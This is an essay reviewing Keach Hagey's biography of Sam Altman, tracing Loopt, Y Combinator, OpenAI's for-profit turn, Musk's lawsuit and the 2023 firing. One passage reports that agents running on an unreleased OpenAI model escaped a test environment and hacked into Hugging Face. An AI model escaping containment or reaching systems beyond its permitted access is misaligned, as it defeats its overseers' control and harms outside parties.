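# Keach Hagey's The Optimist, a biography of Sam Altman and OpenAI

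## The book, its sources and Altman's career before OpenAI

*The Optimist* is a biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, by the journalist Keach Hagey. W. W. Norton published the 384-page book, subtitled *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Race to Invent the Future*, on 20 May 2025. Hagey follows Altman from his childhood in St. Louis through his first startup, his years running the startup investor Y Combinator and the founding of OpenAI, to about the end of 2024. The most dramatic episode is his firing by OpenAI's board on 17 November 2023 and his return within five days.

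OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced generative AI to a mass public when it was released in late 2022. Altman, Elon Musk and others started the organisation in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated purpose is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI defines it in economic terms, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*).

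In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. The nonprofit board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. Investors had no such power, however much they invested.

Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, also comes up throughout the story. Many of its members work on catastrophic risks from AI. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* describes many of OpenAI's "doomers", those most worried about such risks, as part of the movement. An early theory of Altman's firing was that effective altruists had plotted it.

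### How Hagey reported the book

Hagey covers media and technology for the Wall Street Journal. According to the biographical note from Andrew Keen's podcast Keen On America, she was on the team behind the Facebook Files, a series that won a George Polk Award. Her earlier book, *The King of Content*, is about the media owner Sumner Redstone. *The Optimist* grew out of "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader", a profile she and her colleague Berber Jin published in spring 2023, some months before the board fired Altman.

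Hagey first planned to write the book without Altman's help. Altman objected, the two negotiated, and he gave her several long interviews. Norton's page for the book puts the total at more than 200 interviews. A longer description, which InCom-UAB's *The Optimist* reproduces, puts it at more than 250, including interviews with members of Altman's family.

The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* quotes Altman's two objections to the biography. He disliked "the warping of history" that comes from identifying a company or a technological revolution with one person, which he thought was unfair to everyone else who had done the work. He was also superstitious about celebrating too early and considered a biography "a decade or two premature".

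The complaint about credit applies to nearly any biography of a company's head. Hagey gave a decent answer to it in passing when she talked to Keen on Keen On America in May 2025. She argued that OpenAI had come close to collapse when Altman was out, because the funders would have gone with him, and that it still needed him to raise money. If a company depends that much on one person, the person is a reasonable subject for a book. The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because the structure at the centre of Hagey's story was still changing shortly before publication. Her conversation with Keen took place two weeks before the book came out, and its topic was OpenAI's decision, announced the day before they spoke, to abandon its plan to end nonprofit control.

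Interviews with a cooperating subject are good for dates, names and what the subject now says he believed. His consent also tends to make friends and relatives more willing to talk. But the interviews can't settle questions in which he has a stake. Altman told Hagey, for instance, that as a child he was "thinking that someday the computer was going to learn to think". Nobody can check that, and he now runs an AI company. At the start of college he supposedly wrote a list with AI at the top, then nuclear energy, then education. If the paper survives, it would be better evidence, because he would have written it before he had a career to explain. Former colleagues' complaints about him don't depend on his memory, though those people have their own interests and grudges.

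Hagey's access to Altman and his circle doesn't guarantee much insight into Altman's motives. Haggstrom (2025), in *On Sam Altman*, complained that Altman stays "opaque and distant" throughout, and couldn't decide whether to blame the man or the book. The Economist's reviewer wrote that, given this access, the book "could be called the authorised version", but added that it is no hagiography.

Altman's father worked on housing finance, and Hagey links that work to Altman's belief in public funding.

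### Loopt

In 2005, as a second-year computer science student at Stanford, Altman came up with Loopt, a phone service that showed people their friends' locations on a map. He dropped out to build it. Loopt joined the first group of startups at Y Combinator, which gives very young companies a little money and a lot of advice in return for a small stake. According to Audioboom's summary of an interview with Hagey, Altman's storytelling won over investors and Steve Jobs. The investors put in more than $30 million, according to Primack (2012) in Fortune's *M&A* column.

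Loopt's app reported people's whereabouts, which raised fears about who might be watching. Altman responded by "running straight at" those fears, as Hagey puts it. He talked about the dangers to anyone who would listen, and used them to pitch Loopt as the careful company, with strict safeguards against misuse. He also encouraged lawmakers in Washington to write rules for the industry early, and offered Loopt's help in deciding what those rules should say.

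This was good salesmanship, and it may also have been sincere. A founder who worried about stalkers would behave much like one who wanted to look more responsible than his rivals, at least until the safeguards began to cost money. Altman's statements about privacy changed over time, or with his audience. In an interview about location advertising, The Next Web's *Loopt CEO Sam Altman sees new advertising possibilities for location* (2010), he said that privacy concerns were still around but were no longer the top concern, because users liked what they got. He claimed more than 3 million users by then, growing at well over 15% a month. Loopt had earlier told lawmakers that it had over 1 million registered users, which is a weak measure of how many people kept using the service.

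Senior staff at the company tried twice to have the board replace Altman. In Hagey's account, quoted by Shakeel Hashim in his Transformer review, "much of the senior management" told the board that Altman sometimes said things that weren't true, and a dozen senior leaders later called for a new chief executive. The Economist's reviewer cites another grievance from the book, that Altman pursued his own ideas without informing his colleagues. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Altman narrowly kept his job in 2009 after allegations that he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code.

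These complaints don't contradict each other, since a dozen managers can easily have more than one, but they differ a good deal in seriousness. Pursuing a side project without telling anyone is ordinary behaviour for a founder in his early twenties. Telling the staff things that are false is worse, and the reverse-engineering charge, if proved, would have been a legal matter. The board kept him both times, which shows that his financial backers stayed loyal, but not that they thought the managers were wrong. A board may well tolerate a chief executive who isn't always truthful if he is also the one who can raise the next round of funding.

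Loopt never became a business to match its funding. In March 2012 Green Dot, best known for prepaid cards, agreed to buy it, a sale for which Publishers Weekly quotes the phrase "sold for parts." Ohanian (2012), in *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M*, reported that the price included $9.8 million set aside to keep key employees, that the 30 staff would become Green Dot's mobile development team, and that the products would shut down. Green Dot (2012) gave the total as approximately $43 million when the deal closed in April. Excluding the retention money, about $33.6 million remained for the shares, close to what investors had put in.

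### Y Combinator and the disputed departure

The sale did not hurt Altman's standing. Paul Graham, who had founded Y Combinator with his wife Jessica Livingston and two others, had long admired him. Graham once said that you could drop Altman on an island of cannibals and find him king five years later. In 2014 Graham and Livingston made Altman, then 28, president of Y Combinator. The job gave him enormous influence over which young companies got money and introductions.

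Altman used the position to create a nonprofit arm for research and pet projects, including a study of universal basic income, and OpenAI grew out of that arm, Hagey told Keen. OpenAI's use of his time and of Y Combinator's equity drew complaints. Livingston was reportedly "surprised and hurt" to learn how many of his hours OpenAI was taking, and didn't speak to him for years afterwards. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no shares to offer, Altman used Y Combinator equity to help attract people to it. Some partners saw a potential conflict of interest in this, Hagey writes, "or at least an unseemly leveraging of the YC brand for Altman's personal projects". The board that was supposed to oversee him did not function.

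Accounts of how he left differ. The Economist's reviewer, summarising Hagey, says that Livingston "fired him". On the podcast, Keen asked Hagey whether Graham had thrown Altman out over his side projects. She said "Yes, a little bit", then described a "general mutiny" by people who thought Altman had lost focus.

Graham denies that Altman was fired. He wrote in a public statement in 2024 that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. By Graham's account, when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, and he agreed. Graham added that they would have been just as happy if Altman had found another chief executive for OpenAI and stayed. Altman has also said, in public and in depositions, that nobody fired him, and he says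 he did not resist leaving.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a rather different account in the New Yorker. The technology blogger John Gruber quotes the passage at length in *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man …* (Daring Fireball, 2026). Farrow and Marantz reported that by 2018 several partners were frustrated enough with Altman to complain to Graham. Graham and Livingston apparently spoke frankly with Altman, after which Graham began telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Graham is said to have told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time".

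In May 2019 a Y Combinator blog post said that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". Someone later edited the post to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, and the line was then removed. A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he didn't learn until much later.

Graham answered on social media that the partners' distrust had not led him to remove anyone. He also remembered the "lying" remark differently. By his account, a partner told him after Altman resigned that some of the partners, himself included, had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had described all the partners as content, so Altman must have been "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that every president of Y Combinator says the partners are content, and that Altman's successor had been just as mistaken.

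Some of the disagreement is only about the word "fired". Graham told the New Yorker that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply moral pressure. If that is right, Altman was not formally fired, although moral pressure from the founders can have the same result. The accounts do conflict on timing, though. Graham's replies suggest that he learned of the partners' unhappiness after Altman had resigned, while Farrow and Marantz say partners brought it to him by 2018, before the for-profit subsidiary that he names as the trigger. Both can't be true of the same complaints. A message from 2018 would settle it, but the passage quotes none, although Farrow and Marantz say they drew on contemporaneous materials and on several founders and partners.

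Graham also has a financial interest in OpenAI. Citing one unnamed source, Gruber (2026) reported that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of the company, a stake worth more than $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Gruber puts Graham's personal interest in the billions. That gives Graham a reason to defend Altman, but Gruber noted that he does so very little, denying that Altman was fired but never saying that Altman is honest. One might expect Graham to say more if he were protecting his stake. DW reported that Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" under oath in May 2026.

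### Does one pattern recur?

Hagey presents Altman's time at Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI as variations on one story. In rough outline, Altman tells people what they want to hear, or doesn't tell them what he is doing. Senior colleagues stop trusting him and go over his head, but he keeps his backers' support and often gets a bigger job. Hashim writes that many episodes in Hagey's account of his early career are "oddly reminiscent of what was to come at OpenAI".

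Loopt fits this well. The complaints came from many people, went to the board twice and were partly about truthfulness, and the investors kept Altman anyway. But the company was small and young, and plenty of startups run by a first-time chief executive go through a revolt by their managers. Without some idea of how many, it is hard to know how unusual two attempts to remove him in seven years were.

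Y Combinator is a weaker case than Loopt. The best-supported complaints there concern divided attention and the use of equity, neither of which requires lying. The charge of dishonesty rests mostly on a remark that Graham says his colleagues have taken out of context. The outcome also differed, because Altman left Y Combinator. If The New Yorker's account of 2018 is accurate, the two cases are much more alike. Farrow and Marantz also reported that Aaron Swartz, a programmer in the same first Y Combinator group, told friends before his death in 2013 that Altman could never be trusted. That would be an early warning from someone outside both disputes, but the account is second-hand and doesn't include the incident that prompted it.

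Hindsight is a problem for both cases. Hagey finished the book after the firing, when anyone she asked about Loopt already knew that a board had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid". Old colleagues with a story about his candour had a new reason to tell it, while those who remembered a straightforward boss had less to offer a biographer. Hindsight can't have invented the two attempts to replace him at Loopt, but it could easily have coloured the reasons people now give for them.

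Hagey's explanation is fairly mild. According to The Economist, she attributes some of Altman's behaviour to an aversion to conflict and to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. A Y Combinator partner defended him to her as a moral man who avoids conflict, communicates badly and sometimes moves so quickly that he breaks trust. But these traits would lead to much the same complaints as dishonesty. Someone who hates saying no will give two colleagues incompatible assurances, and both will feel that he lied when they compare notes. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require the assurances themselves, their dates and some record of what Altman knew when he gave them. Hagey's evidence from Loopt and Y Combinator is mainly what his colleagues concluded.

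## OpenAI's founding, its turn to profit and Altman's views on AGI

On 25 May 2015, while president of Y Combinator, Altman emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, about artificial intelligence. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", according to The Tech Emails, an online archive of business correspondence. He proposed that the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and that the people working on it could earn startup-style rewards if it succeeded.

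Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI lab, the year before. Musk feared that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, could use AGI to become a dictator.

Altman's argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a second lab also gives the first one a rival to race against. If both cut corners to stay ahead, the world could end up worse off, even if the newcomer has good intentions. The founders tried to address this by making OpenAI a nonprofit, which would have no shareholders pushing it to hurry. Its legal structure therefore mattered far more than it does at most startups.

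Musk had doubts about that structure from the start. In November 2015 Altman sent him a plan for a Delaware nonprofit whose board would consist of Musk, Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders elected later. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him. He also disliked paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock, which he thought muddied their incentives. Some Y Combinator partners later objected to that arrangement for their own reasons.

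OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its founding documents committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" and ruled out private gain.

### What Musk gave

The founders announced $1 billion in commitments. Musk had suggested that figure in an email that OpenAI later published, and had offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. In February 2016 Altman asked him for only $20 million a year for three years. Musk was already wary, and told him he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be headed in the wrong direction.

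Sources disagree about how much Musk gave in the end. In 2024, OpenAI said he had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used a similar figure, over $44 million, in an early ruling, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

In a later ruling, issued in January 2026 after both sides had exchanged documents, she put the total lower, at approximately $38 million (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). It included quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020. She treated these facts as undisputed, so $38 million is the figure to use. The total is large for a young charity, but less than 4% of the $1 billion Musk had offered to back.

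### The struggle over control

According to the emails, OpenAI's need for money began with a project for playing the video game Dota, before the large language models behind ChatGPT that people tend to connect it with. In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk that a large cluster of computers had once let a lab run more experiments but not a bigger one, so a university could keep up with Google. Now, he said, researchers could combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

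A month later Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. The increase would cost about $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run the chips over the next year. He expected spending to keep growing exponentially, and guessed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

Language models then increased OpenAI's costs further, because they kept improving as OpenAI trained bigger ones on more text. But in December 2018 they were still one of several projects. Altman told Musk that month he hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" the following year.

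By the summer of 2017, none of OpenAI's leaders was strongly defending the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, recorded Musk saying in July that it had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman proposed keeping a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, starting a for-profit company in 2018, and eventually becoming a government project, for which he wrote two question marks instead of a date. When OpenAI's program beat top players at one-on-one Dota in August, Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

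The quarrel was over who would run the company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive. His own email of September 2017 is a bit milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would have four board seats and the other founders three, and his influence would fall to about 25% as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members. He had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI.

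Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They doubted that Musk would give up control once he had it and AGI was near, and said that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

In the letter, they also questioned Altman's motives. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they told him, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they praised him for standing his ground against Musk on long-term control when they themselves had let the prospect of money distract them. Sutskever was therefore uneasy about Altman's motives six years before he wrote the memo that preceded the firing, though in 2017 he was more afraid of Musk.

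Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and start something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Brockman gave Musk similar assurances, but his private notes from that autumn don't match them. Musk's lawyers obtained the notes for the lawsuit, and they became public after Hagey's book came out. In September Brockman called the negotiation "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after a meeting with Musk, he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He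 also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

These notes are strong evidence of what Brockman was thinking, since he was not writing to impress anyone. They are much weaker evidence about Altman, who may have been sincerely enthusiastic about the nonprofit in September 2017 and had lost that enthusiasm a year later.

Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would pay for it, but the others refused. They had also considered selling digital tokens to the public, which Musk refused to support. In January 2018 he told them OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and on 20 February he resigned from the board, though he kept paying OpenAI's rent. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately, and he put its chance of mattering next to Google at 0%, "not 1%",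 unless something dramatic changed.

### The capped-profit company

Altman was already looking for the billions in March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, when he told Microsoft about plans for a new commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge quotes the message in the order on FindLaw.

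OpenAI announced the for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new entity. Investors and staff could earn returns up to a cap, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. But the cap was so high that, according to OpenAI's later testimony, profits would have to be "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in what was left. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, investors should "never expect a profit".

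Musk had some warning, since Altman had sent him draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018, but he didn't respond. When the news came out, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk that nearly all the assets were moving or how high the cap was.

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for up to $20 billion of its profits. Microsoft would build OpenAI a supercomputer and be its only cloud provider. It also got an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during that time. Microsoft invested $2 billion more in 2021 and agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, with its profits initially capped at six times the investment in each case. The drop in the cap from twenty times to six suggests that Microsoft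 saw the first $1 billion as a much riskier bet.

Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, partly because of differences over safety and commercial direction. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, another of Altman's former colleagues, founded xAI in 2023. Altman had argued in 2015 that someone more trustworthy than Google should build AGI first, but by 2023 more labs were competing to build it than there would have been without OpenAI.

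Altman was thinking about loosening the nonprofit's control of OpenAI well before the board fired him. In February 2022 he shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The stated reason was the legal risk that a charity might be giving private parties an improper benefit. The firing later gave investors a reason to want the same change.

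According to Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University who reviewed the book, Hagey's view is that Altman outmanoeuvred Musk in OpenAI's early years. The outcome fits that view, because Altman ended up running the for-profit company that Musk had wanted to run. But judging by the 2017 emails, Musk contributed more to his own defeat than that view implies. He asked for more control than Sutskever and Brockman could accept, threatened to cut off the money and then left, convinced that OpenAI would fail without him. Altman's skill is clearer afterwards, when he found a backer in Microsoft and told Musk just enough that Musk could not easily claim ignorance.

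### Musk's lawsuit

Musk thinks that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. He first sued in February 2024 and brought the case in federal court that August. He argued that he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge called the evidence on this unclear but refused to throw the claim out. She had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts created a charitable trust at all. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

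On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle which side was right. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the limit as three years. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. The claim against Microsoft failed as a result. On the verdict form, which The Decoder published, the jury answered only the questions about timing.

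It's easy to see how the jury could have decided that Musk had waited too long. In September 2020, more than three years before he first sued, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promises, because a plaintiff who waits too long may still have had a good case.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his argument that the precedent would let people "loot charities". His appeal seems unlikely to succeed, because appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on questions of fact, such as when he learned enough to sue, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

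### Did nonprofit control put off investors?

In June 2025, a month after OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, Hagey predicted that keeping this control would make it harder for the company to raise money.

OpenAI completed a different reorganisation in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, and Microsoft received 27%. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors, but investors exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares.

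OpenAI has not been short of money since then. In October 2026, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) put the company's value at $730 billion "and rising", while Gruber had used $852 billion that spring. The two figures may well be valuations from before and after the same funding round. The foundation's stake has since fallen to 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. The two stakes shrank by nearly the same proportion, as one would expect if OpenAI had issued a large block of new shares to others. At Gruber's valuation, that block would be worth about $115 billion.

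Hagey therefore seems to have been wrong, but the nonprofit control that investors accepted differed somewhat from what she had described, because OpenAI had since removed the cap on their earnings. Investors may always have objected more to the cap than to nonprofit control. OpenAI might also have raised even more money, or raised it on better terms, without the foundation, though nobody can check that.

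A stock market listing would be a harder test, since public shareholders would have to accept a foundation that chooses the board. After the verdict in May, Semafor wrote that the way was clear for one of the largest listings to date. In September, Altman said that safety rather than business pressure must decide how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). By October, Fortune described the listing as delayed.

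### Altman on the end of the world

Before he founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. His May 2015 email to Musk starts from much the same worry, though the remark sounds like a joke. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made him famous, he repeatedly said AI could mean "lights out for all of us". That year he also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has also favoured public funding of AI.

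After his firing in November 2023, Altman became much quieter about extinction. Haggstrom considers this shift one of the most important things to understand about him and complains that the book says little about it. He thinks readers "deserve to know" whether Altman had seen new evidence that AI was safer than he had feared, or had just realized that it "might be bad for business" to talk about how his product might kill everyone. The business explanation seems more likely, because if Altman had found good evidence that the danger had passed, he could have helped his company by publishing it. Haggstrom also quotes a July 2025 post in which Altman wrote that he was "not sure how i feel about it" after a new model finished his coding project in five minutes.

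Hagey herself thinks that hopes and fears about AI feed the same hype, because a technology that might end the world must be powerful, and investors like powerful technologies. This helps to explain why Altman could talk about doom in 2023 without scaring off investors. He had done something similar with privacy at Loopt, where he turned the product's dangers into a sales pitch. Hagey's view does less to answer Haggstrom, because if fear was good for business, Altman had no commercial reason to stop talking about doom.

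By the autumn of 2026 Altman was talking about the danger again. In August he said he feared that control of AI could end up in too few hands (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Sutskever and Brockman had raised the same fear about Musk in 2017. In September Altman told Fortune that AI companies should put egos and competition aside, and he hinted that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). That month he and Amodei went to the United Nations to ask for oversight of AI.

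Altman's interview with Shontell, published on 5 October, followed a bad summer for OpenAI. Agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said this surprised him and led to the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy. "It was like, 'Okay, we're in a different league now,'" he told her. He resisted calling the wider set of incidents a total loss of control, but said "it all shouldn't happen".

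Shontell also asked Altman about insiders' warnings. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, had recently put the odds of human extinction above one in ten. Altman said that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade was unacceptable, that nobody should take it, and that OpenAI had not and would not. Fortune's *Sam Altman* page also lists an article from 5 October in which, according to the headline, he says the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI. The two statements are compatible, since bad things such as a hacked website are far less serious than extinction.

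The promise about extinction is harder to assess. There is no agreed way to measure the risk, so a company that sincerely meant to stop at 10% might not know when it had reached that level. The promise may also conflict with Altman's argument in 2015 that AI was coming whatever he did, and that it was better for his group to build it than for Google. If he still believes that, he has a reason to continue even when the risk is high, because stopping would leave the work to someone he trusts less.

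## The firing and return of November 2023

At the start of 2023 the nonprofit board had nine members. Three left that year and nobody replaced them. Of the remaining six, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a strategist at a Washington research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November Sutskever and these three dismissed Altman.

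The board said little publicly beyond that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Hagey pieced together its reasons for firing him from interviews, and the Wall Street Journal published much of her account on 28 March 2025. Sutskever later testified that he hadn't spoken to her for the article, so what she wrote about his thinking must have come from other people or from documents.

### The grounds in Hagey's account

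In *OpenAI #12* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the grounds Hagey gives for the firing one by one. Several concern things Altman should have told the directors but didn't. He didn't tell them that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT, or that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. Altman said he owned it temporarily, for tax reasons. Even if that is true, a charity's directors need to know what its chief executive owns to judge whether he has a conflict of interest.

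Other grounds involve the joint safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve major model releases. Altman told the directors that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors about the breach. Later, he told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, could skip the review. The head lawyer denied saying so.

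These incidents differ in how strongly they suggest dishonesty. Microsoft ran the India test, so the complaint against Altman is that he allowed it and kept quiet. He could have made an honest mistake about the three enhancements if he hadn't checked the paperwork. It is harder to make an honest mistake about legal advice that nobody gave, though he could have misunderstood a lawyer.

Murati also had complaints. Brockman reported to her but went directly to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. After she criticised Altman's management, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board.

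Altman had also promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct OpenAI's research. According to Hagey, the company lost months of work as a result.

Hagey calls the last of the board's grounds for firing Altman the most egregious lie. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised its rival Anthropic. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over it, which McCauley had not said. Mowshowitz thinks this alone required the board to fire Altman, because a board can't supervise a chief executive who lies to its members about one another.

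### How the board lost

The directors made Murati interim chief executive and counted on her support. But they didn't tell her why they had fired Altman, even though much of their evidence had come from her. In Hagey's account, they kept quiet largely to protect her as a source. Mowshowitz points out that this can't explain why they didn't tell Murati herself.

Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and then turned against them. She later testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive and feared "the company completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Changing sides therefore didn't mean she had stopped believing that Altman deceived people, since she could also believe that OpenAI wouldn't survive without him.

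Brockman and Pachocki resigned within hours of the firing. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say "There's been an evil coup". The directors had no comparable message. According to Sutskever, when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission. She may have been right in principle, since a charity founded to make AGI safe has no duty to exist forever, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose help the board needed.

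That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that Toner, as he remembered it, was the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. By Monday, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned.

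Microsoft's offer meant that employees could carry out that threat and still have jobs. Many of the staff also had money at stake, because the firing put at risk an upcoming sale of shares to investors at a valuation of $86 billion. The letter is good evidence that employees thought OpenAI needed Altman, but much weaker evidence about whether he had lied to the board, since the board had told them almost nothing.

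Sutskever signed the letter too. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected the staff to cheer the firing, but he said under oath that he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way", which was nearly as bad a misjudgement.

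Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman gave up their own seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. California Insider reported that his conditions for returning included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

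### Sutskever's deposition

Several of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which failed because he had sued too late. On 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed under questioning that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman after the three independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

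Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written, and his answers were often weak. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He got that from Murati, who had got it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He hadn't spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer at the centre of the GPT-4 Turbo complaint. He also didn't know whether the model had gone through the joint safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

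In the memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors could talk to, but he never discussed with the directors whether anyone should follow up. Asked why he hadn't approached those people himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

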